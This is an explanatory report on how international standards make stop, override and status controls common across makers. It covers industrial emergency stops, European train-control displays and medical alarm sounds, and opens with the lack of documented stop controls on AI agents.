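# International standards for human override and status interfaces on deployed AI systems

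## What override and status interfaces are, and how international standards for them are made

Override and status interfaces are the controls and signals through which people stop an automated system, overrule it, or find out what it is doing. Factory machines have much the same emergency stop everywhere, so a worker who has never seen a particular press or conveyor can still find the red button that halts it. AI agents (AI models joined to software that lets them carry out multi-step tasks with tools and accounts) have no equivalent. Someone who knows how to halt one company's agent has to learn how to halt the next company's, if there is a way to do so. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the public documentation of 30 widely used agents and found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of them. It found no documented stop for four agents that act on their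 own. On some of the platforms that businesses use to build agents, the only choice was to stop every agent at once or to withdraw the whole deployment. The researchers did not test the products, so some of those four agents may well have a stop button, but an undocumented one would be hard to find in a hurry.

### Override, stop, safe state, status signal

An override is a human action that replaces or cancels what an automated system is doing or has decided. The system may keep running after an override. For example, a driver who turns the wheel against a lane-keeping assistant overrides it, but the assistant resumes steering a moment later.

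A stop ends the system's activity: somebody presses a button and the conveyor halts. An emergency stop is a stop meant for immediate danger.

After a stop, the system should reach a safe state, a condition in which it causes no further harm. This does not always mean powering off. A self-driving car that cuts its motor in the middle lane of a motorway probably increases the danger. It would be in a safe state if it stopped on the hard shoulder with its hazard lights on. Similarly, if a person halts a software agent halfway through moving customer records from one supplier's system to another's, both copies may be incomplete. The agent might reach a safe state by finishing the current record or undoing the transfer.

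A status signal is a light, sound, symbol or message that shows people whether a system is active, what mode it is in, and whether it needs help. It changes nothing by itself. When an infusion pump beeps because its line is blocked, a nurse still has to clear the line.

### What a standard can make common

People who want stop controls to be the same across companies have to decide which features should match. These could include appearance (colour, symbol, wording, position and sound) and effect (what happens when somebody uses the control). Controls that look the same can easily differ in effect. For example, the same stop symbol could end the current task on one agent and every task in the company on another. A shared appearance would then be worse than none, because it would lead people to act on a wrong expectation.

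A standard can also specify who may use the control. The emergency button on a machine is for anyone within reach. A business is unlikely to want any visitor to be able to halt its payroll software, so stopping that software has to require a key, a password or a legal power. Finally, a standard can set the test that the control must pass, such as how quickly a machine must stop or what share of untrained people must recognise a symbol in a trial. If countries agree only on the test, their products may be equally good but look entirely different.

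A design requirement specifies the form of an interface ("the button shall be red"). A functional requirement specifies what the interface must achieve and leaves the form to the maker ("an operator shall be able to halt the machine within two seconds"). International rule-makers prefer something close to functional requirements. The two main international standards bodies are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). ISO/IEC (2026) tell committees in the 21st edition of their procedural rulebook, the *Directives, Part 1*, to base requirements on performance instead of design "whenever possible", reasoning that this allows innovation and accommodates different technologies. The United Nations (2016) likewise asks, in its agreement on vehicle regulations, for requirements that are "performance oriented wherever appropriate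 and not design-restrictive".

Specifying performance rather than design works well for most products. A brake that stops a car within a given distance does its job whatever it looks like. Interfaces are harder, because someone new to a system recognises its stop control mainly by its likeness to the last one they used. If ten makers each pass a recognition test with their own design, users still have ten designs to learn. But a committee that fixes the form too early ties every maker to its first idea, and one form may not suit every product. A voice assistant, for example, has nowhere to put a red button. The phrases "whenever possible" and "wherever appropriate" allow design requirements where a committee can justify them.

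Graphical symbols have a separate procedure. Under the Directives, anyone who proposes a new symbol must show the need for it, check that it does not overlap with existing ones, and submit it to the ISO or IEC committee that keeps the register, by the time the draft standard goes out for its first general vote. Each approved symbol gets its own number.

### How ISO and IEC make a standard

ISO is a non-governmental organisation whose members are 170 national standards bodies (ISO press release, *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit*, 2025). IEC has a similar membership and covers electrical and electronic technology. Until this month, the two followed partly different procedures. ISO told its members in a letter of 1 May that a single rulebook would replace those procedures from 5 October 2026 (ISO, 2026).

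Only countries can vote, through their national bodies. Companies, ministries and universities take part through these bodies, which nominate experts to the working group that drafts the text. The experts act in a personal capacity and do not formally represent anyone. Outside organisations such as trade associations can obtain "liaison" status, which lets them comment or help with the drafting but not vote. In each committee, a national body chooses to be either a participating member, which must vote, or an observer. Both may vote on the two late drafts.

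A new standard starts with a proposal, usually from a national body or a committee. Participating members have 12 weeks to vote on it. Two-thirds of those voting must approve, and at least four or five of them, depending on the committee's size, must also promise to provide experts for the work. The working group then writes a working draft and revises it until its members agree.

The result goes to the whole committee as a committee draft, normally for eight weeks of comments. Most of the bargaining over technical content happens at this stage. The committee must respond to every comment, and it can circulate further drafts until the chair judges that there is consensus. ISO/IEC define consensus as general agreement, not necessarily unanimous, marked by "the absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important part of the interests concerned. A country or an industry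 that keeps objecting has a right to be heard and to have the committee try to resolve its objection, but it has no veto, and the committee's leadership may record the objection and carry on. If the chair is unsure whether there is consensus, a two-thirds vote can settle the matter.

At the enquiry stage, the draft goes to all national bodies for a 12-week vote. It passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members who vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative. If 27 participating members and 18 other national bodies vote, the draft needs at least 18 votes in favour from the participating members and fails if 12 or more of the 45 votes are negative. It could therefore pass with nine participating members against it, provided that no more than two of the other bodies also voted no. Abstentions are not counted, nor are negative votes without technical comments.

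If the draft passes and needs no technical change, it goes straight to publication. Otherwise the committee revises it and sends out a final draft for a six-week vote under the same two thresholds. No one can change the technical content at that point. Publication follows within six weeks of approval.

A project lapses automatically if it has not reached the final vote within 36 months, with one possible extension of up to 12 months. ISO presents this limit as discipline, and it is strict for standards work, but three years is a long time for AI agents. In 2024 and 2025 alone, companies released or substantially upgraded 24 of the 30 products in the index by Staufer and colleagues. A standard begun just before that period could therefore have reached its final vote after most of the products it covered had been released or upgraded.

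Committees can also publish documents that are quicker to produce but have less authority than an International Standard. When a subject is still developing, they can publish a Technical Specification, which takes a two-thirds vote but skips the general enquiry. For an urgent market need, they can publish a Publicly Available Specification, which needs only a simple majority and lasts six years at most. Both may contain requirements, while a Technical Report may contain only information. ISO/IEC allow competing Technical Specifications on the same subject, and likewise competing Publicly Available Specifications, so these documents don't guarantee a common interface. Two of them could specify different stop symbols, for example. An International Standard such as ISO/IEC 42105, on human oversight of AI, goes through the longer procedure.

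### How a voluntary text becomes binding

ISO and IEC standards are voluntary by default. A buyer can write one into a contract, and a supplier who then departs from it is in breach. A national standards body can adopt one as a national standard, which is still voluntary, and a legislature or regulator can cite one in a rule, which may make it compulsory. Countries do this on their own timetables and sometimes with changes, so the same international standard can have different legal force in different countries.

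In the European Union, some standards are voluntary but have legal effect. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies, among them CEN and CENELEC, to write a standard in support of a particular law. If the Commission is satisfied with the result, it publishes the reference in the EU's Official Journal, and the text becomes a harmonised standard. Authorities then presume that a product made to the standard complies with the legal requirements the standard covers. This is called the presumption of conformity, and an authority can still rebut it. A maker can ignore the standard, but it must then prove that its own solution meets the legal requirements. For many companies, following the standard is cheaper. European standardisers are drafting prEN 18229-3, on human oversight of AI, with the aim of making it a harmonised standard.

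Vehicles have their own system under the United Nations. The negotiating body is the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29). WP.29's *Blue Book* (2019) describes it as the only global forum of its kind. It works with two treaties because countries check cars in two different ways.

The older treaty dates from 1958, and its third revision has been in force since 14 September 2017, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *United Nations Agreement*. It uses type approval, in which a public authority verifies that a type of vehicle or part meets the rules, and the manufacturer then certifies that each item it sells is identical to the approved one. A UN Regulation under this treaty contains technical requirements, the test methods for showing that they are met, and the conditions for approval. After the committee of member countries has established a regulation, the UN Secretary-General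 notifies all of them, and the regulation counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth object within six months. With 60 members, 13 would have to object to block it. Members don't have to respond for a regulation to be adopted, whereas an ISO draft needs their active support.

A country can opt out of any single regulation, or drop it later with a year's notice. It can also keep its own national rules alongside the UN ones. But once it applies a regulation, the United Nations text requires it to accept products that another member has approved under the latest version, "without requiring any further testing, documentation, certification or marking". Under this rule, called mutual recognition, if a German authority has approved a lamp, Japan must admit it without a second test, as long as both countries apply the regulation. A country that finds products failing the technical requirements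 can alert the authority that approved them, and members may ban their sale until the fault is fixed.

The United States uses self-certification, in which the manufacturer declares that a vehicle complies without any prior check by an authority. The 1958 treaty expressly recognises self-certification as another way of applying UN Regulations, although the German car industry association, VDA, argues in *Harmonization of conditions for approval* that self-certification bars the United States from the treaty altogether. Mutual recognition is probably the harder obstacle, because a country that joined and applied a regulation would have to accept foreign authorities' approvals in place of its own procedure.

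So governments wrote a second treaty, the *Agreement concerning the Establishing of Global Technical Regulations for Wheeled Vehicles* (1998), in force since 25 August 2000. Connected Automated Driving's *Worldwide level* explains that the two agreements reflect the split between type approval and self-certification, and that no single certification system covers the world. A global technical regulation under the 1998 treaty contains requirements and tests but no approval procedure, and countries do not recognise each other's certificates under it. Adoption takes consensus, so a single objection at the vote blocks it. A country that votes in favour has to put the text through its own rule-making process, and may still decide not to adopt it. If the United States and Germany both adopted such a text for a warning lamp, the lamp could look the same and pass the same test in both countries,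 but the maker would certify it in the United States and a public authority would approve it in Germany.

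## The emergency stop on industrial machinery

Factory machines have similar emergency stops because two international standards describe them. *Safety of machinery* (ISO 13850, 2015) covers what the stop must do, whether the machine runs on electricity, compressed air or hydraulic pressure. It applies to every machine except hand-held and hand-operated ones and those on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk, so it covers presses, conveyors, robot cells and bottling lines from makers whose products otherwise have little in common. IEC 60204-1, on the electrical equipment of machines, covers how to build the stop electrically.

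### What a worker can count on

ISO 13850 calls for a red emergency stop actuator (the part a person pushes or pulls) and, where there is a surface behind it, a yellow background as far as practicable. The shape is less restricted. A press usually has a mushroom-headed button, and a long conveyor may have a rope along its side that people can pull from anywhere.

Most of the other requirements in ISO 13850 concern what the stop does. Suppose a worker on a packaging line sees the rollers catch a colleague's sleeve and hits the nearest button. That single action must be enough to trigger the stop, without a password or a second confirmation. The stop takes priority over every other function in every operating mode, but it must not interfere with protective functions such as fire suppression or the release of trapped people. The button latches, staying down until someone releases it by hand.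 No start command works while it is down, so a supervisor at the main panel who doesn't know about the accident cannot restart the rollers. Even after the button is released, the machine must stay still until it receives a new start command, because whoever released the button may not be able to see a person still inside the machine.

ISO also requires a design in which the decision to press the emergency stop "does not require the consideration of the resultant effects". The maker therefore has to work out in advance what a stop would do at any point in the machine's cycle, so that the worker doesn't have to. If a grinding machine holds its workpiece with a magnet, for example, cutting power to both the magnet and the motor could throw the workpiece across the room, so the magnet has to stay on for the machine to reach a safe state.

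Each button has what ISO 13850 calls a span of control, the section of machinery that it stops. The default is the whole machine. On a line of linked machines, stopping everything could create new hazards or halt production unnecessarily, so the maker may divide the line into zones. Buttons that look the same can then stop different sections, and a worker could press one that doesn't stop the dangerous part. The maker has to place and mark the buttons so that people can tell which section each one stops. This is about the closest parallel in machinery to an AI agent's stop control that might end one task or all of them.

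The stop must also be reliable. ISO 13850 requires at least performance level c, or safety integrity level 1 on a parallel scale. At level c, the average chance of a fault that would prevent the stop from working is between one and three in a million per hour of operation. At the worse end of that range, a thousand machines that each run 4,000 hours a year would produce about 12 such faults a year. This minimum is fairly modest, and a manufacturer whose risk assessment shows a greater danger must exceed it.

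ISO 13850 is a general standard, and where a standard for a particular kind of machine differs from it, the machine-specific standard takes precedence. Makers of textile machines and makers of cranes may therefore depart from ISO 13850 in different places while complying with their own standards.

### Why some emergency stops keep the power on

IEC 60204-1 distinguishes three stop categories. In a category 0 stop, the control system immediately removes power from the moving parts. In a category 1 stop, it keeps the power on to bring the parts to a controlled stop, then removes the power. A category 2 stop is also controlled, but the power stays on afterwards.

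Only categories 0 and 1 may serve as an emergency stop. Category 2 leaves the motor powered so the machine can resume at once, which is useful for routine pauses, such as when a robot holds its position while an operator loads the next part. In an emergency, leaving the power on is dangerous because a fault in the controls could move the arm with somebody's hand in the way.

Cutting power at once is probably the safer of the two permitted options for a light conveyor with plenty of friction, but not necessarily for a heavy rotating part, which can store a lot of energy. A solid steel drum with a mass of 400 kg and a radius of 0.5 m has a moment of inertia (its resistance to changes in rotation) of ½ × 400 × 0.5² = 50 kg·m². At 1,500 revolutions a minute, or about 157 radians a second, it carries about 617 kilojoules of energy, roughly as much as a 1.5-tonne car at 100 km/h.

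The drum's stopping time under a steady braking torque is its moment of inertia times its speed, divided by the torque. Suppose that after a category 0 stop only friction slows the drum, with a torque of 15 newton-metres. The drum then takes 50 × 157 ÷ 15 ≈ 523 seconds, or almost nine minutes, to stop, and turns about 6,500 times. In a category 1 stop, the motor can act as a brake. If it supplies 500 newton-metres, the drum stops in about 16 seconds and 200 turns, and the control system then removes the power.

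The figures are illustrative. In a different design, a category 0 stop might be just as quick if a strong mechanical brake springs shut when the power is cut. Category 1 also depends on the motor and its controls still working, so designers often add a timer that cuts the power after a set delay, even if the part is still moving. For robot arms, the path can matter as much as the stopping time. If the power is cut and a brake clamps each joint, the joints may slow at different rates and swing the arm off its programmed path, which a controlled stop can prevent.

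ISO 13850 standardizes the appearance of the emergency stop button but lets the designer choose the stop category to suit the machine, so a worker doesn't need to know which category applies.

### From European law to an international standard

European legislation did much to bring about the common text. The Machinery Directive of 1989 replaced the member states' separate safety requirements with a single set, which included an emergency stop on most machines. The European standards bodies wrote EN 418, published in 1992, to give makers a way to comply. ISO published its own standard in 1996 and revised it in 2006 and 2015, and Europe replaced EN 418 with the ISO text. The European edition of ISO (2015) replaced EN ISO 13850:2008, and its catalogue record still lists a later version of the directive, 98/37/EC. This order of events probably made agreement easier, because makers who wanted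 to sell in Europe already had a legal reason to fit a particular kind of stop, and few would lose sales if their rivals' buttons looked the same.

The text has also outlasted Britain's membership of the EU. In *Safety of machinery*, BSI, Britain's national standards body, recommends its edition to organisations operating in or with the United Kingdom and notes that it takes account of the EU's Machinery Directive.

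The United States has its own standard for nearly the same control. NFPA 79, the National Fire Protection Association's electrical standard for industrial machinery, uses the same three stop categories, allows only categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop, and requires a red actuator on a yellow background. The federal workplace safety agency, OSHA, has not made ISO 13850 compulsory. OSHA's general colour code requires red for emergency stop buttons, but it uses yellow to mark caution and physical hazards and does not require it behind the button. A manufacturer cannot rely on NFPA 79 for a presumption of conformity in Europe.

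The red emergency stop button has stayed much the same for decades, though committees have kept reworking the standards around it. The 2015 edition of ISO 13850 is still current, but on 15 October 2025 ISO opened a periodical review, in which members decide whether to keep, revise or withdraw it. The standard cites the 2005 edition of IEC 60204-1, and under its rule on dated references only that edition applies, even though IEC published a sixth edition in 2016 and amended it in 2021. ISO members are also considering a draft revision of ISO 13849-2, the part of ISO's *Safety of machinery* series that covers how makers validate safety-related controls.

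### Buttons that may be dead

A fixed emergency stop button is wired to the machine, but a wireless control panel, such as a crane operator or robot programmer might carry, relies on a radio link that can fail. The battery may be flat, the panel may be out of range, or somebody may have paired it with a different machine. The red button looks the same whether or not it works. Because it also looks like other emergency stops, a worker may reach for it in an emergency and lose several seconds before realising that pressing it has done nothing.

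Standards committees at first kept the emergency stop label off wireless controls. The 2005 edition of IEC 60204-1 required a clear stop control on wireless panels but did not let makers label it as an emergency stop, even if it had the same effect on the machine. People could therefore still trust the label where it appeared, but they might not recognise the stop control on a wireless panel.

ISO 13850:2015 allows emergency stops on portable panels under certain conditions. At least one emergency stop has to be permanently available on the machine itself, so that nobody depends entirely on the panel. The manufacturer also has to prevent confusion between connected and disconnected buttons, for example by lighting the button from inside so that it appears red only while connected, fitting a cover that closes over a disconnected button, or providing a proper place to store unused panels. The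 lit button also serves as a status signal. If the lamp fails, a working button looks disconnected, which is a nuisance but less dangerous than a disconnected button that looks connected. Storage is probably the weakest method, because it relies on people putting the panel away.

The machine can also stop by itself if it receives no valid signal from the panel within a set time. The European standard for wireless machine controls, EN 62745:2017, deals with this kind of control system and refers to ISO 13850. Interference on the radio link can halt production when nobody is in danger, so a maker has to weigh that risk against the risk of stopping too late when setting the delay.

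ISO 13850 has a separate clause on resetting the stop from a wireless panel. Someone could carry the panel around a corner and release the button there without seeing whether anyone is still near the machine.

### The escalator at Davis station

Even a working emergency stop button in a standard colour helps only if somebody presses it. Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey, 40, fell at the bottom of a moving escalator at Davis station in Somerville, Massachusetts, which is run by the Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority (MBTA). The mechanism caught his clothing, which tightened around his throat. According to Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* (2026), about 12 people walked past. According to Infobae's *Revelaron imágenes del trágico accidente donde un hombre murió atrapado* (2026), two tried briefly to help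 him, but nobody pressed the emergency stop. An MBTA employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, more than 20 minutes after the fall. McCluskey died ten days later.

Reports conflict about the call for help. Elevator World reported that a passer-by phoned 911 roughly 18 minutes after the fall, whereas Infobae reported that nobody had contacted the emergency services before the employee arrived. The local prosecutor's investigation was still open in May.

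Escalators in the United States have their own safety code, ASME A17.1, so the accident did not test ISO 13850 itself. But the escalator had the same kind of control, a marked red button that anyone could press. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) is a legal study that treats the escalator as the simplest case in a wider theory of stopping. Perez points out that some riders were willing to intervene, but none of them reached for the button.

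The video does not show why bystanders did not press the stop button. Some may have taken McCluskey for drunk or asleep, and others may have thought that the button was for staff. General indifference is a weak explanation, since Perez cites research by Philpot and colleagues on camera footage from several countries in which at least one bystander stepped in during nine out of ten public conflicts (though a fight is easier to recognise as an emergency than a man lying on the floor). The two people who tried to help matter most for the design of stop controls, because they saw that he was in trouble but either missed the button or did not think of stopping the machine. A transit authority cannot train everyone who enters a station to think of this, as a factory can with its workers.

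Other accidents support the design. On 31 July 2026, the same escalator caught a woman's clothing and a fellow rider hit the stop, according to Elevator World's *MBTA Escalators Incident Resulting in Man's Death Sees Second Mishap* (2026). Perez puts the delay at about two minutes, and the woman's hand was injured. The City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026) describes a June accident in that neighbouring city, in which an escalator trapped a person by their loose clothing. Passers-by pressed the button, and rescuers freed the person unhurt. In an earlier failure at Boston's Back Bay station, an escalator full of people ran backwards, injuring nine. CBS News' *MBTA Says Inspectors Checked Escalator 3 Weeks Before It Malfunctioned* reports that a passenger found the red button and pressed it. Another rider, quoted in NECN's *MBTA investigates Back Bay escalator malfunction that injured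 9*, thought the injuries would otherwise have been much worse.

A handful of incidents can't show how often people press the button when they should, particularly as a quick stop with no injuries rarely makes the news. The July rescue also followed an MBTA campaign reminding riders to use the buttons and months of publicity about McCluskey's death. Either of these, or a more alert fellow rider, could explain the difference. Still, untrained people found the control and used it in time to help, which would have been less likely if every station had its own design.

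More publicity is risky because an escalator's emergency stop is abrupt. Perez notes that a needless one can injure riders, and contrasts it with the "glide stop" for ordinary halts, which brings the steps to rest gently within 60 inches (about 1.5 metres). Washington's transit authority once left its escalator buttons unpublicised for fear of pranksters. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. London lets anyone press the button and makes misuse an offence, but it may be impossible to find out afterwards who pressed it.

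ISO 13850 limits how much the safety of a factory machine depends on someone pressing a button. It classes the emergency stop as a "complementary protective measure", which manufacturers may not substitute for guards and other safeguards. A press still needs a barrier that keeps hands out, and workers who climb inside a machine to repair it cannot rely on the emergency stop to prevent an unexpected start. By the same reasoning, an accident like the one at Davis station calls for both a better button and an escalator that stops by itself when it catches someone's clothing.

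## The driver's display in European train control

An emergency stop has to make sense to people who have never seen the machine before. Train drivers are trained for their equipment, but those who cross borders have a similar problem, because European countries each developed their own systems for braking a train that goes too fast or runs past a red signal. These include PZB in Germany, KVB in France and TPWS in Britain, and each has its own lamps, sounds and buttons in the cab. A locomotive on an international route needs the equipment for every line it uses, and its driver has to know how to acknowledge a warning or get past a failed signal under each system.

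The European Train Control System (ETCS) is supposed to replace these national systems. Trackside equipment or a radio link sends the train a speed limit and a limit on how far it may go. An on-board computer brakes the train if the driver exceeds either limit, and a screen shows the driver both limits and what the computer is doing. Several companies make the on-board equipment, but the EU Agency for Railways (ERA) controls a single specification for the screen. It mostly sets design requirements for the symbols, colours, sounds and layout, and it includes a control for overriding a stop.

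### What the driver sees

ERA's *ETCS control elements (CNT)*, a chapter of the agency's handbook for drivers, lists more than 100 numbered symbols and gives most of them a fixed place on the screen. The largest instrument is a speed dial with a coloured arc around it. If the permitted speed is 140 km/h and nothing ahead requires the train to slow down, the pointer and the arc from zero to 140 are grey. If the train goes slightly too fast, the pointer and the part of the arc above 140 turn orange. If it goes fast enough for the computer to apply the brakes, they turn red.

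In ERA's examples of a train approaching a 60 km/h limit, the arc between 60 and 140 km/h is white when the limit is 941 metres away and the driver doesn't yet need to brake. It is yellow at 760 metres, when braking is necessary. One sound plays once if the train exceeds the permitted speed, and another plays continuously when the train is close to automatic braking.

A symbol beside the dial shows the mode, which determines how much the computer supervises and how much it leaves to the driver. In Full Supervision, the computer has the speed limits and the distance the train may travel. In On Sight, the driver has to watch for obstacles on the track. In Staff Responsible, the driver has to make sure the route is clear. Requests to acknowledge a change of mode appear in a different place, so a driver doesn't mistake a proposed mode for the current one. Drivers generally have to acknowledge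 a change when it leaves more of the work to them. ERA lists acknowledgement symbols for On Sight, Staff Responsible and six other modes, but not for Full Supervision.

Newer versions of ETCS can work with automatic driving, in which another computer controls the motors and brakes while the driver supervises. The screen has separate symbols to show that automatic driving is selected, ready, engaged or disengaging, or that it has failed. ETCS still enforces the speed and distance limits, and the automatic driving equipment does not control the emergency brake.

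Cabs still differ. Suppliers can build the display as a touch screen or with physical keys around the edge, and a few functions are in different places on the two types. The location of related switches elsewhere in the cab depends on the train. System messages appear in English unless the driver chooses another language. When a train runs under one of the older national systems, the specification no longer fixes where the symbol for that mode appears.

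### Passing the end of a movement authority

ETCS gives each train a movement authority, which is permission to run as far as a particular point. If the train passes that point without permission, the computer "trips" it by applying the emergency brake. The override exists for cases where faulty signalling equipment prevents a train from proceeding. For example, a broken detector may make an empty section of track appear occupied, so that ETCS does not authorise a train to enter it.

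ERA's *Authorising the passing of an EOA (OVR)* sets out the procedure for passing an end of authority (EOA). The signaller first gives the driver a standard order, European Instruction 1, for that particular EOA, along with any instructions about the movement. The driver then checks the speed limit, selects the override button, and selects a second button for the EOA.

The second button works only if the train is at or below a set speed, is in a mode that permits an override, and has validated train data and a running number. None of these conditions requires an order from the signaller. The specification sets who may use the override, and ERA's rules forbid drivers to use it without that order, but the equipment apparently has no lock to stop them.

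A symbol on the screen then shows that the override is active, and the driver can move off under a low speed limit. The override suppresses the trip until the train passes the old end of authority or reaches a set distance or time limit. It also ends if the train receives a new movement authority or an order to stop, or switches to certain other modes. If it ends before the train has passed the end of authority, the driver must start another override.

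On a line with ETCS, the train normally continues in Staff Responsible mode, still under a speed limit. ERA makes the driver fully responsible for driving during an override. An override is much narrower than switching the system off, because the computer keeps running and the override suspends only one automatic reaction, briefly and at low speed.

### The same buttons, different limits

The countries have not agreed on how low the speed should be or how long the override should last. These limits are among ETCS's "national values", which ERA's *National values* defines as values sent to a train when it enters a railway administration's network, reflecting that administration's rules. The train keeps them until it receives new ones, often at a national border (ERA, 2023).

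DB Netz (2022), which then operated most of Germany's railway tracks, published its national values in a letter to manufacturers and users of ETCS. Its limits for an override depend on the type of line. Level 2 lines send information to trains continuously by radio, whereas Level 1 lines send it only at certain points. The last column of the table gives the limits for a train moving from a Level 2 line to one with PZB, the older German system.

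| Override limit in Germany, January 2022 | Level 2 lines | Level 1 lines with limited supervision | Change from Level 2 to PZB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest speed for starting an override | 40 km/h | 20 km/h | 40 km/h |
| Highest speed during an override | 40 km/h | 20 km/h | 40 km/h |
| Longest distance | 400 m | 400 m | 5 m |
| Longest time | 255 s | 255 s | 5 s |

At 40 km/h, a train covers 400 metres in 36 seconds, so on a Level 2 line the distance limit usually takes effect well before the time limit. The time limit takes effect first only if the train averages less than about 6 km/h.

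The very short limits at the change to PZB probably prevent an override from continuing without being shown to the driver. According to ERA, the symbol for an active override disappears when the train comes under a national system. In that mode, only the distance and time limits can end the override. With German values, it lasts at most another five metres or five seconds.

Swedish values from 2015 were stricter. The train had to be stationary before the driver could start an override, which lasted for no more than 100 metres. If a train had stopped 150 metres short of the end of its authority, one override would be enough on a German Level 2 line. Under the Swedish values, the override would run out after 100 metres, and the driver would have to stop the train and start a second override for the last 50.

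National values affect other controls too. Sweden's allowed drivers to tell the computer that the rails were slippery, but DB Netz's did not. On trains with more recent software, the white arc that gives early notice of a lower speed limit appears only if the national values call for it. The meaning of one DB Netz value depends on the train's software. Older software reads it as a braking rate of 3.05 m/s², and newer software reads it as an instruction to keep the next target speed and distance on the screen, so two drivers on the same line may see different information.

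Some of the values also vary within a country. In Britain, infrastructure managers set them to suit particular areas, according to the *National Values Standard* from RSSB, the British rail industry's safety and standards body. RSSB's *ERTMS/ETCS National Values* withdrew an earlier requirement that each value be the same throughout a national area. RSSB's *ERTMS/ETCS DMI National Requirements* sets out Britain's own rules for displays that show speed in miles per hour.

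Because the screen looks the same everywhere, a driver may expect one country's limits to apply in the next. The risk is smaller on a train than with most machines, because the computer applies the local limits itself and disables the override button when the train is moving too fast. Drivers can also learn the differences before they work across a border. Allowing the limits to differ let countries adopt the common screen without giving up all of their own operating rules, which probably made agreement much easier.

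### Why the railways could agree

For a time, the display was covered by a technical specification that CENELEC, the European electrical standards body, published in 2005. SIST's *Railway applications* (2006) is the Slovenian edition. ERA has since taken over the ETCS part of the screen, and CENELEC's *Railway applications* (2021) covers only the information outside ERA's document. Under a cab-display standard published by BSI, ERA's document should prevail if the two conflict.

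ERA's text is also legally binding, because it is on ERA's list of mandatory specifications, which is part of the signalling rules in the European Commission's *Règlement d’exécution (UE) 2023/1695 de la Commission* (2023). Suppliers cannot substitute their own design, as they could under a harmonised standard. EU countries also lack the general right to opt out that they would have with a UN vehicle regulation, although railway law allows some exemptions.

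Testing makes the law effective in practice. An independent body has to assess a supplier's on-board equipment against the specifications, and a new train needs an authorisation before it can run. A supplier would therefore struggle to sell an override button that departed from the specifications, even to a railway that preferred it. The rail industry also has fewer buyers and suppliers than most, which probably made it easier for them to accept a single text.

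Even so, the process has been slow. The Commission adopted the current rules in August 2023, including a new generation of specifications called Baseline 4. It had to amend them in March 2026, partly because Baseline 4 equipment needed new test procedures. The changes took effect on 5 May 2026 (ERA, *Amendment to the CCS TSI Enters into Force*, 2026). Europe's Rail (2025), a European research partnership, expected ERA to recommend the next set of changes to the Commission at the end of 2026 and another at the end of 2028. The Commission must then turn each recommendation into law.

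Trains last for decades, so old and new versions of ETCS have to work together. The 2023 rules introduced one set of specifications for three system versions, 2.1, 2.2 and 3.0. The European Commission explains that an error now needs correcting only once. But a train that supports only the older functions cannot meet all the specifications, so ERA had to list those that do not apply to it. ERA's *Exceptions for on-board reduced envelopes of ETCS system versions* (2024) runs to 326 pages, 23 of them on the display. The agency took almost 15 months to go from the first draft to the first release.

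Railways pay for the equipment, software updates, tests and new authorisations this requires. They also have to keep the older systems working during the changeover, which is far from complete. RSSB's *National Values Standard* describes only a small number of lines in the UK as ready for the new signalling. A train that uses both kinds of line needs ETCS as well as the national equipment, so a common interface can mean an extra system in the cab for many years.

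### When the status information was wrong

The Cambrian Coast line in Wales has used ETCS since 2011, in a pilot installation that replaced lineside signals. On the morning of 20 October 2017, four trains ran without receiving any of the line's temporary speed restrictions. Nobody was hurt, but one train approached a level crossing at 80 km/h where the temporary limit was 30 km/h, according to *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), the report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB).

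The limit was there to give people at the crossing enough warning. If they could see a train 20 seconds before it reached them at 30 km/h, they would have had 7.5 seconds at 80 km/h.

The fault began the previous evening, when a signalling computer restarted automatically and failed to load the restrictions. A screen wrongly showed them as loaded and ready to send to trains, as Network Rail's *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* explains. Signallers had no indication that anything was wrong, according to Modern Railways. They found out when a driver reported that long-standing restrictions were missing from the cab display.

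Drivers could not tell from the cab display alone that a restriction was missing, because the display looks the same when a line has no restriction. They could spot the error only by knowing the line or remembering the printed notices that list temporary limits. A forum post, *RAIB report 17/2019 published* (2019), reproduces what appears to be a passage from the investigators' report. In it, the investigators warn that staff rely heavily on the speeds ETCS shows, and that these may override their memory of the notices. They therefore stress that the system must meet safety integrity level 4, the strictest of four levels. By comparison, the minimum for emergency stops on machinery is level 1.

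ERA's specification for the driver's screen could not have prevented this failure. It defines how a restriction looks once the train has received it, but the fault was in the signalling computer, and the misleading screen was the one the signallers used. They might have noticed sooner if their screen had shown what each train had received instead of what the system was supposed to be ready to send.

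RAIB's recommendations dealt with how a railway buys and checks such a system. RAIB wanted the client to state what safety evidence it expects from each supplier, keep that evidence traceable for the life of the project, and choose suppliers able to deliver a safe system. Stewart (2024), in *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line*, told RAIB that the rail regulator closed two of the recommendations in March 2024, more than six years after the four trains had run.

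## Alarm sounds on medical equipment

Hospital staff have sometimes not known what an alarm sound meant, even when the monitor had detected the right condition and played the right sound for it. The problem on the Cambrian Coast line was different, because staff there could read their screens easily but some of the information was wrong or missing.

Many of these sounds follow IEC 60601-1-8, an international standard for alarms on medical electrical equipment. Its committee adopted a set of short melodies, each for a different kind of problem, without testing them on representative users. Experiments then showed that people confused the melodies, and in 2020 IEC recommended a different set.

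### One set of sounds for every maker

Hospitals usually buy devices separately and over many years, so one room can contain alarm sounds from several manufacturers. An anaesthetic workstation with a few added modules might produce 20 or more. Wee (2014), in *A Human Factors Evaluation of Auditory Displays in Medical Electrical Equipment*, describes an early test in which 21 anaesthetic clinicians heard recordings of 19 alarms from anaesthesia equipment and identified only 34% of them. In another test, at a Canadian hospital, participants recognised about 10 to 15 of 26 operating-room alarms. Clinicians probably do better at work, where they can often anticipate problems.

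IEC 60601-1-8 standardizes how medical equipment signals the urgency of an alarm. Manufacturers use a risk analysis to assign each alarm a high, medium or low priority, according to the European edition, CENELEC's *EN 60601-1-8:2007/A2:2021* (2021). A high-priority alarm has five quick pulses, three and then two, played twice. A medium-priority alarm has three slower pulses, and a low-priority alarm can be a single tone or a two-note chime.

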